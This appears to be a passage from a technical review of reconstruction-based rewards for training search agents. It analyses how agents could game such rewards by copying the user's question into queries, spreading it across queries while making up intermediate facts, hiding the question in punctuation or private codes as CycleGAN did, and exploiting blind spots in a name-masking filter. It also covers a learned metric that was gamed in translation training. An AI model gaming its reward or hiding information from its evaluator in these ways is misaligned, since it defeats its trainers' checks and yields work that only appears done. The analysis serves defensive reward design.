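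Several features of the experiment may have protected it from copying. The model was already a specialised translation system, and a marker specified the output language. Most importantly, Attia and Fikri applied the reward to the step that translates back into English. They did not directly reward the first translation for being easy to reverse, whereas Cycle-Consistent Search gives that reward directly to the agent that writes the trajectory.

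### Where a search agent can repeat the question

A search agent writes queries and a final response, and either can reveal the question if the reconstructor receives it.

The simplest leak is a query that repeats the whole question. In one example from An and colleagues, the user asks which pianist born in 1954 composed a piece called *Wenji*, and the agent sends almost the same words to the search engine. The search fails, because the top result is about Liu Wenjin, a composer born in 1937. A reconstructor that could read the query would still recover the question almost perfectly.

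The leak can also build up over several ordinary queries. To answer another question in the same paper, the agent must find the county of a village on the Isis River, 75 miles from an Australian city of about 225,000 people. It searches for an Australian city of that size, then for a village on the Isis River, and then for the distance between the river and Hobart. The agent never finds the county. Together, its queries still contain most of the question, though none repeats all of it.

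A good first query for the Burj Khalifa question unavoidably shares some words with it, because any sensible search has to begin with the building and its architect. Even with all the search results deleted, the question would be fairly easy to reconstruct from the complete run, because its queries are for an architect, a birthplace and a population, in that order. An agent could exploit this by making up an architect's name for the second query and a city for the third, and ignoring the results. The user's question would still be clear from the queries.

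The final response leaks the question because people expect an answer to come with some context. "About 2.7 million" alone would reveal little about the question, but the response in the complete run restates nearly all of it. A failed search can leak just as much. If the agent ends with "I could not find the population of the city where the architect of the Burj Khalifa was born," the response contains the whole question and no answer, and a reward based on reconstruction would still be close to its maximum.

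### One copy in a group of five

GRPO compares each trajectory with others for the same question, so a copy also affects how the honest searches are scored. An and colleagues sample five trajectories per question. Suppose that one of the five copies the question and finds nothing useful, and that the reconstructor reads everything. The rewards in this table are invented for illustration:

| Trajectory | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the copy were absent |
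|---|---|---|---|
| Copied question, useless results | 0.95 | +1.92 | |
| Best honest search | 0.70 | 0 | +1.51 |
| Second honest search | 0.65 | −0.38 | +0.30 |
| Third honest search | 0.60 | −0.77 | −0.90 |
| Fourth honest search | 0.60 | −0.77 | −0.90 |

The mean reward is 0.70 and the standard deviation is about 0.13, so the copy's advantage is 0.25 / 0.13, or about 1.9. The largest advantage possible in a group of five is 2. Training makes the copy much more probable but does not reinforce the best honest search, whose reward equals the mean. The second honest search becomes less probable, although it would have become more probable without the copy.

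Copying can spread even if it is rare at first. If 1% of trajectories are copies, about 5% of groups of five contain at least one. As copies become more common, training discourages honest searches more strongly. In a group with three copies at 0.95 and two honest searches at 0.70 and 0.60, the better honest search now has an advantage of −0.86. Once all five trajectories are copies with the same reward, every advantage is zero, and only the small penalty that GRPO usually includes for drifting from the original model still discourages copying.

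### Information hidden without copied words

Copied words are easy to find because a program can compare the trajectory with the question, but an output can also encode the input without visibly resembling it. The best-known case comes from CycleGAN, a 2017 system that turned images of horses into images of zebras and back.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned a photograph into a map, and another turned the map back into a photograph. The recovered photographs were almost identical to the originals, including details that the maps did not appear to show. One photograph had black dots on a white roof. The map showed that area as solid grey, but the recovered photograph had the dots in exactly the same places as the original.

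When the researchers increased the contrast of the maps, they found faint variations in areas that looked empty. They then added random noise to the maps to see how much of the recovered photograph depended on these variations. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too weak for a person to notice, did nearly the maximum damage to the photograph. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across the image had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in tiny differences between neighbouring pixels, not in the map's roads and buildings.

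The training objective made this almost inevitable. A map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of each tree, so many different photographs correspond to the same map. The networks could therefore satisfy the cycle requirement only by adding the missing information to the map. A separate requirement that the maps look realistic kept the additions faint. Chu and colleagues also found that they could make the second network produce almost any photograph they chose by adding a weak signal to an unrelated map. The signal they needed became weaker as training went on, which suggests that the second network was becoming more sensitive to such signals while the first learned to write them.

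Text has fewer places to hide information than an image, but an agent needs only a few to encode a question. In the earlier example, the user asks one of eight equally likely questions. An agent that sends three queries could end each one with or without a question mark. That gives $2^3 = 8$ patterns, one for each question, so the punctuation alone can carry all 3 bits. A filter that deleted every word the queries share with the question would leave the question marks in place. The agent could also encode the question in the order of its queries or its choice between synonyms.

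A code like this works only if the reconstructor can decode it. A fixed reconstructor can't decode the question marks, but two models that train together could develop a private code, as the two CycleGAN networks did. Even a fixed reconstructor can recover a lot that a comparison of words would miss. For example, if the agent translates an English question into French and uses that as a query, hardly any words match except names, but any capable language model can translate it back.

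## Hiding copied words from the reconstructor

An and colleagues filter the trajectory before the reconstructor reads it, to try to stop copying from raising the reward. Their filter deletes the agent's final response and replaces the names in its queries with type tags such as [LOC]. It leaves the search results unchanged, so the reconstructor has to find the missing names there. The filter is only a partial defence, because most of the words in a question are not names.

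### The two operations

The filter, written $\psi$, has two steps. One cuts off the final response $a_T$. The other is entity masking, which turns each query $a_t$ into a masked query $\tilde{a}_t$. The reconstructor then receives

$$\psi(\tau) = (\tilde{a}_1, o_1, \dots, \tilde{a}_{T-1}, o_{T-1})$$

The search engine still gets the full query, and only the reconstructor's copy has tags in it.

If the final response is removed from the reconstructor's input, the reconstructor cannot use words copied there. The agent then earns nothing for restating the question in its response, including in an apology that gives no answer. The reward also no longer depends on whether the answer is right.

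Masking needs a program that can find names. An and colleagues use *bert-base-NER*, a small public model developed by dslim, with about 110 million parameters. It labels each piece of a text as part of a location (LOC), an organisation (ORG), a person's name (PER) or a miscellaneous entity (MISC), or as none of these. The miscellaneous type is broad, covering both "Australian" and the title of a piece of music in the examples from An and colleagues.

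### The Burj Khalifa run after filtering

This is the complete run from earlier, as the reconstructor sees it:

| Step | Masked query | Search result | What the tag stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who is the architect of the [LOC]? | Adrian Smith is the chief architect who designed the Burj Khalifa | Burj Khalifa |
| 2 | Where was [PER] born? | Adrian Smith was born in Chicago | Adrian Smith |
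| 3 | What is the population of [LOC]? | The population of Chicago is about 2.7 million | Chicago |
| 4 | (deleted) | | |

Each result contains the name removed from its query. In step 1, the result describes someone as the architect of the Burj Khalifa, so the [LOC] in the query must be the Burj Khalifa. The person in the second query is the architect from the first result, and the place in the third query is the birthplace from the second result. A reader can therefore combine the three queries into one question about the population of the city where the architect of the Burj Khalifa was born. "Burj Khalifa" is the only name this question needs, since Smith and Chicago are intermediate answers.

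If the first search had returned nothing about the Burj Khalifa, the reader would know that the question began with the architect of some building, but not which building. Without the mask, the query would have revealed the building.

An and colleagues show this in the failed search for the composer of *Wenji*. The agent sent the user's question to the search engine word for word, but the reconstructor received "Which pianist born in 1954 composed [MISC1]?" The search result about Liu Wenjin didn't show that the missing title was *Wenji*, and the run got a low reward.

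In the paper's example of a high reward, the agent had to find out which scientist lived longer, George Adomian or Edward Keonjian. The first query again repeated the question, with both names masked, and the result gave Keonjian's dates, 1909 to 1999. The second query, "[PER1] lifespan", returned Adomian's dates, 1922 to 1996. The results now contained both names and everything needed for the answer.

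### Why the masked queries stay in

A stricter filter would delete the queries too and show the reconstructor only the search results. This would remove every word the agent wrote, along with any code hidden in its punctuation.

Search results contain much more than the agent was looking for. Each search in this system can return ten snippets, so three searches can return thirty. Snippets about Adrian Smith might mention his birthplace, his firm and several other towers. A reader who saw only the snippets would have to guess which of these facts mattered, but the query "Where was [PER] born?" shows that it was his birthplace. The sequence of queries also shows how the facts fit together. Without it, a reader with pages about a tower, an architect and a city could think of many questions that connect them. An and colleagues got better agents when the reconstructor saw masked queries and results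 than when it saw results alone.

### Robots whose actions the decoder never sees

Researchers who train simulated robots faced a similar choice in 2018 and hid the actions completely. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN), wanted a robot to learn many distinct skills without a reward for any particular task. Before each attempt, their software draws a random label $z$ and gives it to the robot's control program. A second model, the discriminator, looks at the robot's state $s$, such as its position and speed, and guesses the label. The reward is

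$$r = \log q_\phi(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $q_\phi(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true label and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that label in the first place. This is a reconstruction reward in which the label takes the place of the question. Robots trained with it learned to run, hop and do flips.

The full objective also covers the actions:

$$I(S; Z) + H(A \mid S) - I(A; Z \mid S)$$

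The first term is the information that states carry about the label. The second favours varied actions. The third penalises any information about the label that is in the actions but not in the state. To justify leaving actions out, Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robot arm holding a cup. If the cup doesn't move, an observer can't tell how hard the arm is gripping it.

VALOR, a related method, is closer to the search problem because its decoder reads a whole trajectory. In *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018) removed the actions from that trajectory because the agent could otherwise use them to signal the label and ignore its environment. A search agent that copies the question into a query likewise signals the question through its own action, regardless of what the search returns.

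The VALOR decoder also reads only 11 evenly spaced states and uses only the changes between them. Two different ways of standing still therefore look the same to it, and it mostly misses fast jittering. It keeps the states in order, because two behaviours can pass through the same states in a different order. Hiding the actions still did not guarantee useful behaviour. Achiam and colleagues found no natural crawling or walking on a simulated humanoid.

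Hiding all actions suits robots better than search agents. A robot's skill label means nothing before training, so the robot can learn any movement for it that the decoder can recognise. A user's question already has a fixed meaning, which the search results alone may not reveal. A robot also has to move to change its state, while a search agent can change what it observes just by typing. Search engines look for pages that match the query, so many of the agent's own words come back in the results and would remain there even if the queries were deleted.

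### Masking the source instead of the output

A designer can also hide words in the input, as DuPO does with numbers in mathematics problems. Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021) used this in *The Summary Loop* to train a model to summarise news articles without example summaries. Their program blanks out 15 words that are frequent in the article but rare in other articles. A second model reads the summary and the blanked article and tries to fill the gaps. The reward rises with the number of gaps it fills correctly, and a smaller part of the reward is for fluent English.

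The second model could fill 33.4% of the gaps with no summary at all, just from the rest of the article. Laban and colleagues subtract this share so that the reward covers only what the summary contributes:

| Text given to the second model | Average length (words) | Gaps filled (%) | After subtraction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 33.4 | 0 |
| Human summaries, Newsroom dataset | 23 | 52.5 | 19.1 |
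| First 24 words of the article | 24 | 53.7 | 20.3 |
| Human summaries, CNN/Daily Mail dataset | 46 | 72.6 | 39.2 |
| First 46 words of the article | 46 | 64.9 | 31.5 |

Copying the opening of the article did slightly better than a human summary at 24 words but clearly worse at 46. The summary has no mask, so only the word limit discourages copying, because each copied word takes up space that a more informative one could have used.

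The model still copied a lot. During the first two days of one ten-day training run, it mainly learned to copy text from the article. The average copied passage in the final summaries was 7.8 words long, compared with 4.2 in human summaries and 14.8 and 25.2 in those of two earlier systems. Some models also learned to write every summary in the form "X talks with Y about the Z", filling in names from the article and often getting the facts wrong. To discourage such repetition, Laban and colleagues reduced the reward for any summary with a word that had appeared in the same position in more than half of the last 100 summaries.

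Copying important words is part of a summariser's job, so a length limit may be enough protection. A search agent's queries are supposed to find new information, but an agent can easily copy a whole 15-word question into one query. A length limit tight enough to prevent this would also rule out many good queries.

### What a filter does to the information

Filtering a trajectory cannot add information about the question. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory:

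$$I(Q; \psi(\mathcal{T})) \leq I(Q; \mathcal{T})$$

The filtered trajectory gives the reader no information beyond what the original contains, because the filter works from the trajectory alone. A filter that compared the queries with the question and blanked out every shared word could add information, because its blanks would show which of the agent's words came from the question.

Masking also changes where the information comes from. In an unfiltered run, an ideal reader learns everything about the question from the queries and nothing more from the results. Suppose there are eight equally likely questions, which ask for either the architect or the structural engineer of one of four towers. The agent copies the question into its only query:

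| What the reader sees | Bits from the query | Bits from the results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full query, any results | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Masked query, results that name the tower | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Masked query, useless results | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The masked query still shows whether the question is about an architect or an engineer, which gives one bit. The other two bits now depend on the search, as An and colleagues intended. But the table also shows the limit of their method, since a copied question receives the full 3 bits whenever the results name the tower, whether or not they name its architect.

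The zero in the last row is a slight simplification. The page about Liu Wenjin probably came up because his name resembles *Wenji*, and a reader who knew how the search engine worked might be able to guess the missing title from it.

The inequality applies to ideal readers, but a real reconstructor can do better after filtering. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) explains this with encrypted messages. An intercepted message may contain an opponent's plans, so its mutual information with those plans is high, but it is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. Decryption creates information that this reader can use, even though it adds none in the classical sense. Similarly, deleting a long and misleading final response could help a reconstructor recover the question, so a rise in the reward after filtering would not contradict the inequality.

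An and colleagues call their two operations "information bottlenecks". The term comes from Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, where it has a narrower meaning. Their method looks for a compressed version $\tilde{X}$ of some data $X$ that keeps what matters for another variable $Y$. For instance, a transcript of a speech keeps the words and drops the sound of the voice. The best compression minimises

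$$I(\tilde{X}; X) - \beta \, I(\tilde{X}; Y)$$

The first term penalises all the information the compressed version retains, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to the relevant part. At $\beta = 0$ the best choice is to discard everything, and a larger $\beta$ allows more detail. The filter in Cycle-Consistent Search has no such penalty and no parameter to tune. It deletes whatever the tagger recognises as a name, regardless of how much information that name carries about the question.

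A classical bottleneck would not solve the copying problem anyway. Let $X$ be the trajectory and $Y$ the question. If the trajectory contains a copy of the question, keeping only that copy uses 3 bits in the example with eight questions and preserves all 3 bits of information about the question. No other compression can do better when $\beta$ is above 1, so the method would keep the copy and discard the search results. The penalty in DIAYN is more selective because it applies only to information that the actions carry beyond what is in the states. In a search agent, however, it would also penalize the relations that make the masked queries worth keeping.

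### What entity masking misses

In the masked query about *Wenji*, six of the seven words survive. Here are four queries before and after masking, the first two from An and colleagues and the others made up:

| Query | After masking | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Which pianist born in 1954 composed Wenji? | Which pianist born in 1954 composed [MISC]? | The profession, the year and the relation |
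| Australian city with population of approximately 225,000 | [MISC] city with population of approximately 225,000 | The exact figure from the question |
| architect of the world's tallest building | unchanged | A description that identifies the Burj Khalifa |
| Why do leaves change colour in autumn? | unchanged | The whole question |

The last row is the most serious because many questions contain no names. The mask does nothing for those questions, so only removing the final response protects the reward.

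The tagger has no category for dates or numbers, although they are easy to find. In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a model to retrieve documents that help it fill blanks in sentences. They chose the blanks with a tagger trained on the same news data as the one in Cycle-Consistent Search, and added a simple text pattern to catch dates. *MaskSearch* (2025) trains search agents on a similar task and uses a language model to pick out names, specialist terms and numerical values.

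**Names the tagger misses.** The tagger finds 91.9% of names in its own test set of news stories. If it missed the other 8.1% independently, more than one in five runs with three names would leave at least one visible. According to dslim, it also sometimes tags only part of a word, which could leave the rest of the name readable unless another program cleans up the output.

Names are harder for a tagger to find in search queries than in news. Malmasi, Fang and colleagues (2022) point out in *MultiCoNER* that news articles have long sentences, capital letters and many well-known people and places, which all help the tagger. Queries are short and often in lower case. Titles of books and films are especially difficult because they can look like ordinary phrases, such as *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In a 2017 competition, the top system found only 8% of the names of creative works. A standard model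 that Malmasi and colleagues trained on their own data averaged 54% on F1, a score that both missed names and false alarms reduce.

Misspellings make taggers less accurate on average. Fetahu, Kar and colleagues (2023) report in *SemEval-2023 Task 2* that the systems in a later competition scored about 10% lower on text with deliberately added noise. But the tagger can handle some errors. In the run about the two scientists, the agent typed "Goerge Adomian", and the mask still covered the name.

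These error rates could rise during training. Suppose the tagger misses "burj khalifa" in lower case. A run that happened to write the name that way would reveal it even if its search failed, and would score higher than similar runs that capitalized it. GRPO would then make lower-case queries more common, even if the model had no representation of the tagger.

The filter does not change the search results, so if a page contains the user's question, the reconstructor receives the question in full. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when agents search the web for answers to published medical exam questions. It measured overlap as the length of the longest stretch of text shared by the page and the question, divided by the length of the question. For MedMCQA, a widely copied question set, the agent retrieved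 a page with the question's wording but not the answer for 298 of 2,089 questions. For MedXpertQA, this happened for one of 2,450 questions. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether the training questions are already online.

Guu and colleagues had a related problem. If their model could retrieve the document a sentence came from, it could read the missing word there and would learn to look for exact matches instead of relevant documents, so they excluded that document. A designer of a search reward could similarly hide any result that shares a long passage with the question, but for short questions this would also remove good results. For example, the result in the Burj Khalifa run contains "who designed the Burj Khalifa", which would be almost the entire text of a simpler question.

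### A whole question in one query

The largest gap is one that better name detection would not close. Suppose an agent sends the whole Burj Khalifa question to the search engine and then stops. The reconstructor sees:

> What is the population of the city where the architect of the [LOC] was born?

Only the building is missing. The search engine received the full query, so at least one of the ten snippets will very probably mention the Burj Khalifa. A reader can then restore the question exactly, even though the agent has found neither the birthplace nor the population. If runs were scored only on similarity, this one would score as high as the complete one.

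The copied query about *Wenji* failed because the piece is obscure and the search results did not include its name. For well-known subjects the results nearly always include the name, so the mask alone probably catches few copied questions about them. An and colleagues also instruct the reconstructor to refuse if the results do not support everything in the queries. Whether a copied question earns a reward then depends on how reliably a language model follows that instruction.

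Masking also fails to expose an agent that spreads the question over three queries and makes up the architect and the city. Its masked queries would look the same as those of the complete run. The results would no longer be consistent with each other, but a reconstructor that ignored this could still infer the user's question from the pattern of the queries.

### The cost of hiding too much

Masking more words to stop the leak can make a question impossible to reconstruct even from a good search. Suppose the user asks whether the architect of the Burj Khalifa was born in a city of more than two million people. A perfect search finds that the architect was born in Chicago, which has about 2.7 million people. The two million threshold comes from the user and may not appear in any search result. If the filter masks numbers, the reconstructor can't recover the threshold even from the best possible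 run.

Masking names causes a smaller problem of the same kind. The Burj Khalifa was called the Burj Dubai until it opened in 2010. If the results use only the old name, the reconstructor will probably write that name, and a good search will lose some reward. Masking ordinary nouns would do more damage. "Who is the [MASK] of the [LOC]?" no longer distinguishes the architect from the structural engineer, and a page about the tower may well name both. If the filter masked every informative word, the queries would be nearly useless, and the reward would have the same weakness as one based on results alone.

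Laban and colleagues describe the same balance in summarisation. Too many blanks make the text impossible to fill in, and too few give the model little incentive to include much in its summary. They tried 10, 12, 15 and 20 blanks and saw only small differences. The number of blanks probably matters more for search queries, because a query may have only five or six words, whereas a news article still has hundreds left after 20 are blanked.

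GRPO cancels out some of these losses. If a mask lowers the reward of all five trajectories for a question by the same amount, the mean falls by that amount too, and the advantages do not change. A mask does harm when it hides the information that distinguishes a good search from a bad one. If good and bad searches then earn the same reward, the agent learns nothing from that question.

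## Choosing a fixed reconstructor and a similarity measure

After filtering a trajectory, a designer needs a model to reconstruct the question from it and a way to measure how similar the reconstruction is to the original. An and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial language model from Google, as the reconstructor and measured similarity with Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Neither model changes during training.

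### What the reconstructor is told to do

A fixed reconstructor rules out a private code with the agent, but it also gets no practice at the task, so its behaviour depends heavily on its instructions. An and colleagues ask Gemini for the one question that best explains why the agent ran these searches, under several restrictions:

- Every name, date or other fact in the question must appear in the search results. Gemini may not fill gaps from its own knowledge.
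- The question must keep every condition in the queries, even if a simpler question would fit the results better.
- The question must explain why each search was necessary.

Gemini must output "N/A" and nothing else if the results don't identify the masked names, if they contradict or fail to support the rest of the queries, or if several questions remain plausible.

The ban on outside knowledge is needed because Gemini could often guess a masked name. If a query asks who designed the 828-metre [LOC], Gemini can probably fill in "Burj Khalifa" without any search results. Language models don't reliably ignore facts learned in training, so the instruction probably makes such guesses less common but doesn't eliminate them.

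The other rules go beyond reconstruction. If an agent copies the whole Burj Khalifa question into one query and then stops, the question is easy to recover, but Gemini should still output "N/A" because the search results contain no information about a birthplace or a population. The reward therefore depends on Gemini's judgment of the search results as well as on whether the question can be recovered. This judgment is narrower than a rubric judge's, since Gemini never sees the agent's final response.

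This judging can also penalise good searches. Suppose an agent looks up the tower's structural engineer by mistake, then notices and finds the architect. A question that accounts for every search would have to mention both people, so it would differ from the user's. The problem is worse when the user's question has a false premise. If a user asks what year Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, a good search will show that the prize was for something else. The results then contradict the query, and the rules require "N/A".

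In their ablation, An and colleagues compared versions of the method that show Gemini different parts of the trajectory. They didn't compare Gemini with another reconstructor, or these instructions with a plain request to guess the question, so it is unclear how much of the protection against copying comes from the mask and how much from the refusal rule.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the agents' answers in the main experiments, so an agent that adapted to Gemini might in principle raise both its reconstruction reward and its grades. The risk is limited because the grader compares the final response with a stored correct answer, and the reward is not computed from that response.

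### The score for a refusal

Qwen3-Embedding-4B turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the original question $q$ and the recovered question $\hat{q}$:

$$r = \frac{E(q) \cdot E(\hat{q})}{\|E(q)\| \, \|E(\hat{q})\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. "N/A" has an embedding like any other text, and An and colleagues describe no special score for it. A refusal therefore receives a score equal to the similarity between "N/A" and the question, which is not necessarily zero.

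Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, handled refusals differently. They trained a model to recover a text from another model's activations, the numbers that model computes internally while reading. To score a recovered text, they had a language model answer questions from it, told that model always to give its best guess, and gave any refusal they detected a score of zero.

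The exact score for "N/A" matters less than one might think, because GRPO compares trajectories only within their group. Suppose one of five trajectories leads to the right question, with a similarity of 0.95, and one leads to the structural engineer's birthplace, with 0.85. The other three end in "N/A". These similarities are invented:

| Trajectory | Advantage if "N/A" scores 0.30 | Advantage if "N/A" scores 0 |
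|---|---|---|
| Right question | +1.39 | +1.33 |
| Question about the engineer | +1.05 | +1.11 |
| Three refusals | −0.81 each | −0.81 each |

Either way, training strongly reinforces the search about the wrong person. That search is consistent and well supported, so it doesn't cause Gemini to refuse, and refusals on other trajectories lower the group's mean reward. If all five trajectories end in "N/A", the agent learns nothing from the question. With a reconstructor that always guessed, the agent would still get some credit for getting closer.

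### What each measure lets through

Two recovered questions show how the measures differ. One is a correct paraphrase: "How many people live in the place where the person who designed the Burj Khalifa was born?" The other is wrong: "What is the population of the city where the structural engineer of the Burj Khalifa was born?"

| Measure | Correct paraphrase | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
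| Share of the original's word pairs that reappear | 33% | 87% |
| Embedding similarity | Probably high | Probably high |

Exact match suits DuPO's hidden numbers because the right value can be written only one way. A whole question can be worded many ways, so exact match would give nearly every trajectory a score of zero. N-gram overlap counts the short word sequences that two texts share, and here it gives the wrong question a much higher score. Embedding similarity gives the paraphrase a high score but may barely penalise the change of person.

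Log-likelihood, the measure in An and colleagues' theoretical objective, doesn't compare two questions at all. It is the log-probability that the reconstructor gives to the original question, word for word. That splits into two parts, one for the question's meaning $m$ and one for its wording $w$:

$$\log P(q \mid \tau) = \log P(m \mid \tau) + \log P(w \mid m, \tau)$$

Suppose a question has eight equally natural wordings. If nothing in the trajectory indicates which one was used, the second term is −3 bits. GRPO removes this penalty if it is the same for every trajectory in the group. But an agent that copies the user's phrasing into a query can bring the term close to zero and gain almost 3 bits, even if a reader already knew what the question meant. Entity masking leaves most of the phrasing in place, so log-likelihood would reward this copying. Embedding similarity gives much less credit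 for exact wording, which is a good reason to prefer it even though it fits the theory less well.

Embedding similarity has a different weakness, which is that loosely related texts can score nearly as high as close copies. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, measured both word overlap and embedding similarity. In one test, a model continued passages from books. On average, its continuations contained only 1.5% of the true text's sequences of three or more words, yet their cosine similarity to the true text was 0.827. In another test, a model reproduced 47.7% of such sequences from worked solutions, and the similarity was 0.975, only about 0.15 higher.

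Yin and colleagues used a larger model than An and colleagues did, from the same family, and compared passages much longer than a question, so the numbers may differ for search. Training can still work with a narrow range because GRPO magnifies small differences, but it also magnifies the embedding model's errors.

### Round-trip translation with three rewards

Attia and Fikri compared several similarity measures in the same training loop. They used the 600-million-parameter and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for about 200 languages. For each English sentence, the model samples four translations into the other language, then four translations of each back into English. The reward is the similarity between the original sentence and each recovered one, and GRPO updates the model on the translation back into English. The same model translates in both directions,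 so training in one direction can improve the other. Attia and Fikri trained on only the English sentences from 6,000 sentence pairs.

Their main reward was chrF++, which compares short sequences of characters as well as words. It combines precision $P$, the share of the recovered sentence's sequences that are in the original, with recall $R$, the share of the original's sequences that are in the recovered sentence:

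$$\text{chrF++} = \frac{(1 + \beta^2) \, P \, R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

The weight $\beta$ sets the importance of recall. To test the model, they translated new English sentences and compared the results with human translations, again using chrF++:

| Language | 600M before | 600M after | 1.3B before | 1.3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Aymara | 24.38 | 28.13 | 26.01 | 28.73 |
| Wolof | 20.73 | 23.96 | 24.73 | 26.66 |
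| Russian | 48.80 | 52.79 | 50.10 | 55.16 |
| Friulian | 45.75 | 47.61 | 49.41 | 50.76 |
| Dyula | 18.03 | 22.50 | 18.24 | 22.97 |
| Bhojpuri | 43.07 | 43.97 | 44.31 | 44.77 |

These rows give average gains of 3.0 points for the smaller model and 2.7 for the larger. Attia and Fikri print higher averages for the untrained models than their rows imply, and using those averages would make the gains look smaller. Training on the same loop with an ordinary loss instead of a reward gave averages of 35.15 and 37.17, compared with 36.49 and 38.18 for reinforcement learning.

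They then compared three rewards in six combinations of model and language, covering four of the languages. The translations into the other language improved by an average of 1.60 chrF++ points with BLEU as the reward, 2.41 with BLEU and chrF++ together, and 2.47 with chrF++ alone. Attia and Fikri explain that BLEU finds few matches when the translations are poor. For example, chrF++ gives some credit for "designer" in place of "designed", while BLEU gives none.

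The comparison may favour the chrF++ reward because chrF++ was also the test score. But the reward compared English sentences and the test compared sentences in the other language, so the model could not simply have learned to raise the test score. Other measures gave mostly similar results. A separate language model rated the translations more natural in five of the six languages and slightly less natural in Bhojpuri. For Russian, the learned metric COMET rose from 0.84 to 0.86.

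### When the reward rose and the translations got worse

Attia and Fikri also tried BLEURT as the reward for the smaller model on Central Aymara. BLEURT is a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a sentence against a reference. The BLEURT score of the recovered English rose quickly, while the chrF++ score of the translations into Aymara collapsed. Attia and Fikri do not show what the model wrote, so it is unclear which weakness in BLEURT the model exploited.

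This was one run with one model and one language, but the difference has a plausible explanation. A sentence has to match the original to get a perfect chrF++ score, but a learned metric can give high scores to sentences unlike any it saw in training. Reinforcement learning is an efficient way to find such sentences.

The danger is probably smaller in Cycle-Consistent Search, even though its similarity measure is also a neural network. In round-trip training, the model being trained writes the sentence that BLEURT scores. A search agent can only influence the recovered question that Gemini writes, and Gemini normally writes an ordinary English question or "N/A". This advantage of a fixed reconstructor is unrelated to private codes.

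### Words left in the original language

A translation that keeps English words is easier to translate back. Attia and Fikri list copying among the failures they monitored but give no figure for it. Their examples show no wholesale copying. In a Wolof sentence about rheumatic illnesses, the trained model kept "spondylitis ankylosing" and "Bechterew", but the human translator kept nearly the same terms. In a Friulian sentence, both kept "PB", for peanut butter.

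One example looks more like a leak, though a single word could easily be chance. For a sentence about someone who often switches hobbies, the untrained model wrote "hobby" in its Friulian translation, and the trained model wrote the English plural, "hobbies". The human translation contains neither word.

Names kept from the source can also hide a bad translation. One English sentence says that Sweden's forensic medicine agency, Rättsmedicinalverket, had started running some tests. The trained model's Wolof translation keeps the Swedish name, but its English gloss describes "the French national bank of Sweden". The long name raises the score on a character-based measure, even though the translation describes the wrong organisation. The translation is still an improvement on the untrained model's output, which only repeated one meaningless word.

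### Adding a check on the language

An embedding model that handles several languages may give similar scores to the same meaning in any of them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, where they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Tibetan-Chinese translation. Without a further check, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese in one output. Their reward was not a reconstruction reward, since it measured similarity to a stored reference translation.

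Their remedy was a simple program that looks at which script each character belongs to. It gives 1 for text in a single language and 0 for a mixture. The embedding reward has a weight of 1.5 and the language check a weight of 1. They also set the embedding reward to zero below a threshold $\tau_0$ and rescale it above:

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \max\left(0, \frac{s - \tau_0}{1 - \tau_0}\right)$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity. A threshold like this would turn any "N/A" below it into a true zero. It would also erase the differences between weak trajectories.

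| Reward | Embedding similarity to the reference |
|---|---|
| Embedding and language check | 0.716 |
| BLEU and language check | 0.638 |
| BLEU, embedding and language check | 0.618 |
| BLEU and embedding, no language check | 0.231 |

Removing the language check did far more damage than changing the similarity measure. The embedding reward's lead over BLEU is weaker evidence because the test score is also an embedding similarity. Ordinary training on the reference translations scored 0.828, higher than all four, but it harmed the model's Chinese reading comprehension more.

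Other translation researchers have added a second measure to block a known exploit. Liu and colleagues' model had switched languages under a learned score, so they added checks on the language and on whether the words of the two sentences correspond. *Translation with Thought* combined COMET with BLEU, and the two scores then rose together during training.

Adding rewards can fail if one varies much more than the other, because GRPO normalises only the total, so the more variable reward dominates. *MO-GRPO* (2025) normalises each reward separately before adding them. In one experiment on translation into Chinese, 68.7% of outputs from a model trained with ordinary GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% with separate normalisation.

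### When word-for-word recovery is the aim

Yin and colleagues wanted exact wording, because they were trying to find out whether a text had been in a model's training data. They gave the model the start of the text and rewarded it for reproducing the rest. Their hypothesis was that reinforcement learning brings out text the model has already memorised more easily than text it has never seen. They used three lexical scores:

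- the share of the true text's distinct words that appear in the output;
- the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the true text;
- the share of the true text's sequences of three or more words that appear in the output.

All three measure recall, so a model could raise them by writing more. Yin and colleagues therefore reduced the score of any output more than one and a half times as long as the true text, or less than two thirds as long. An output twice as long as the true text loses half its score. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for recalling the points in human critiques learned to write far too many critiques. Adding precision to the score worked for a while, but with longer training the model began repeating identical critiques.

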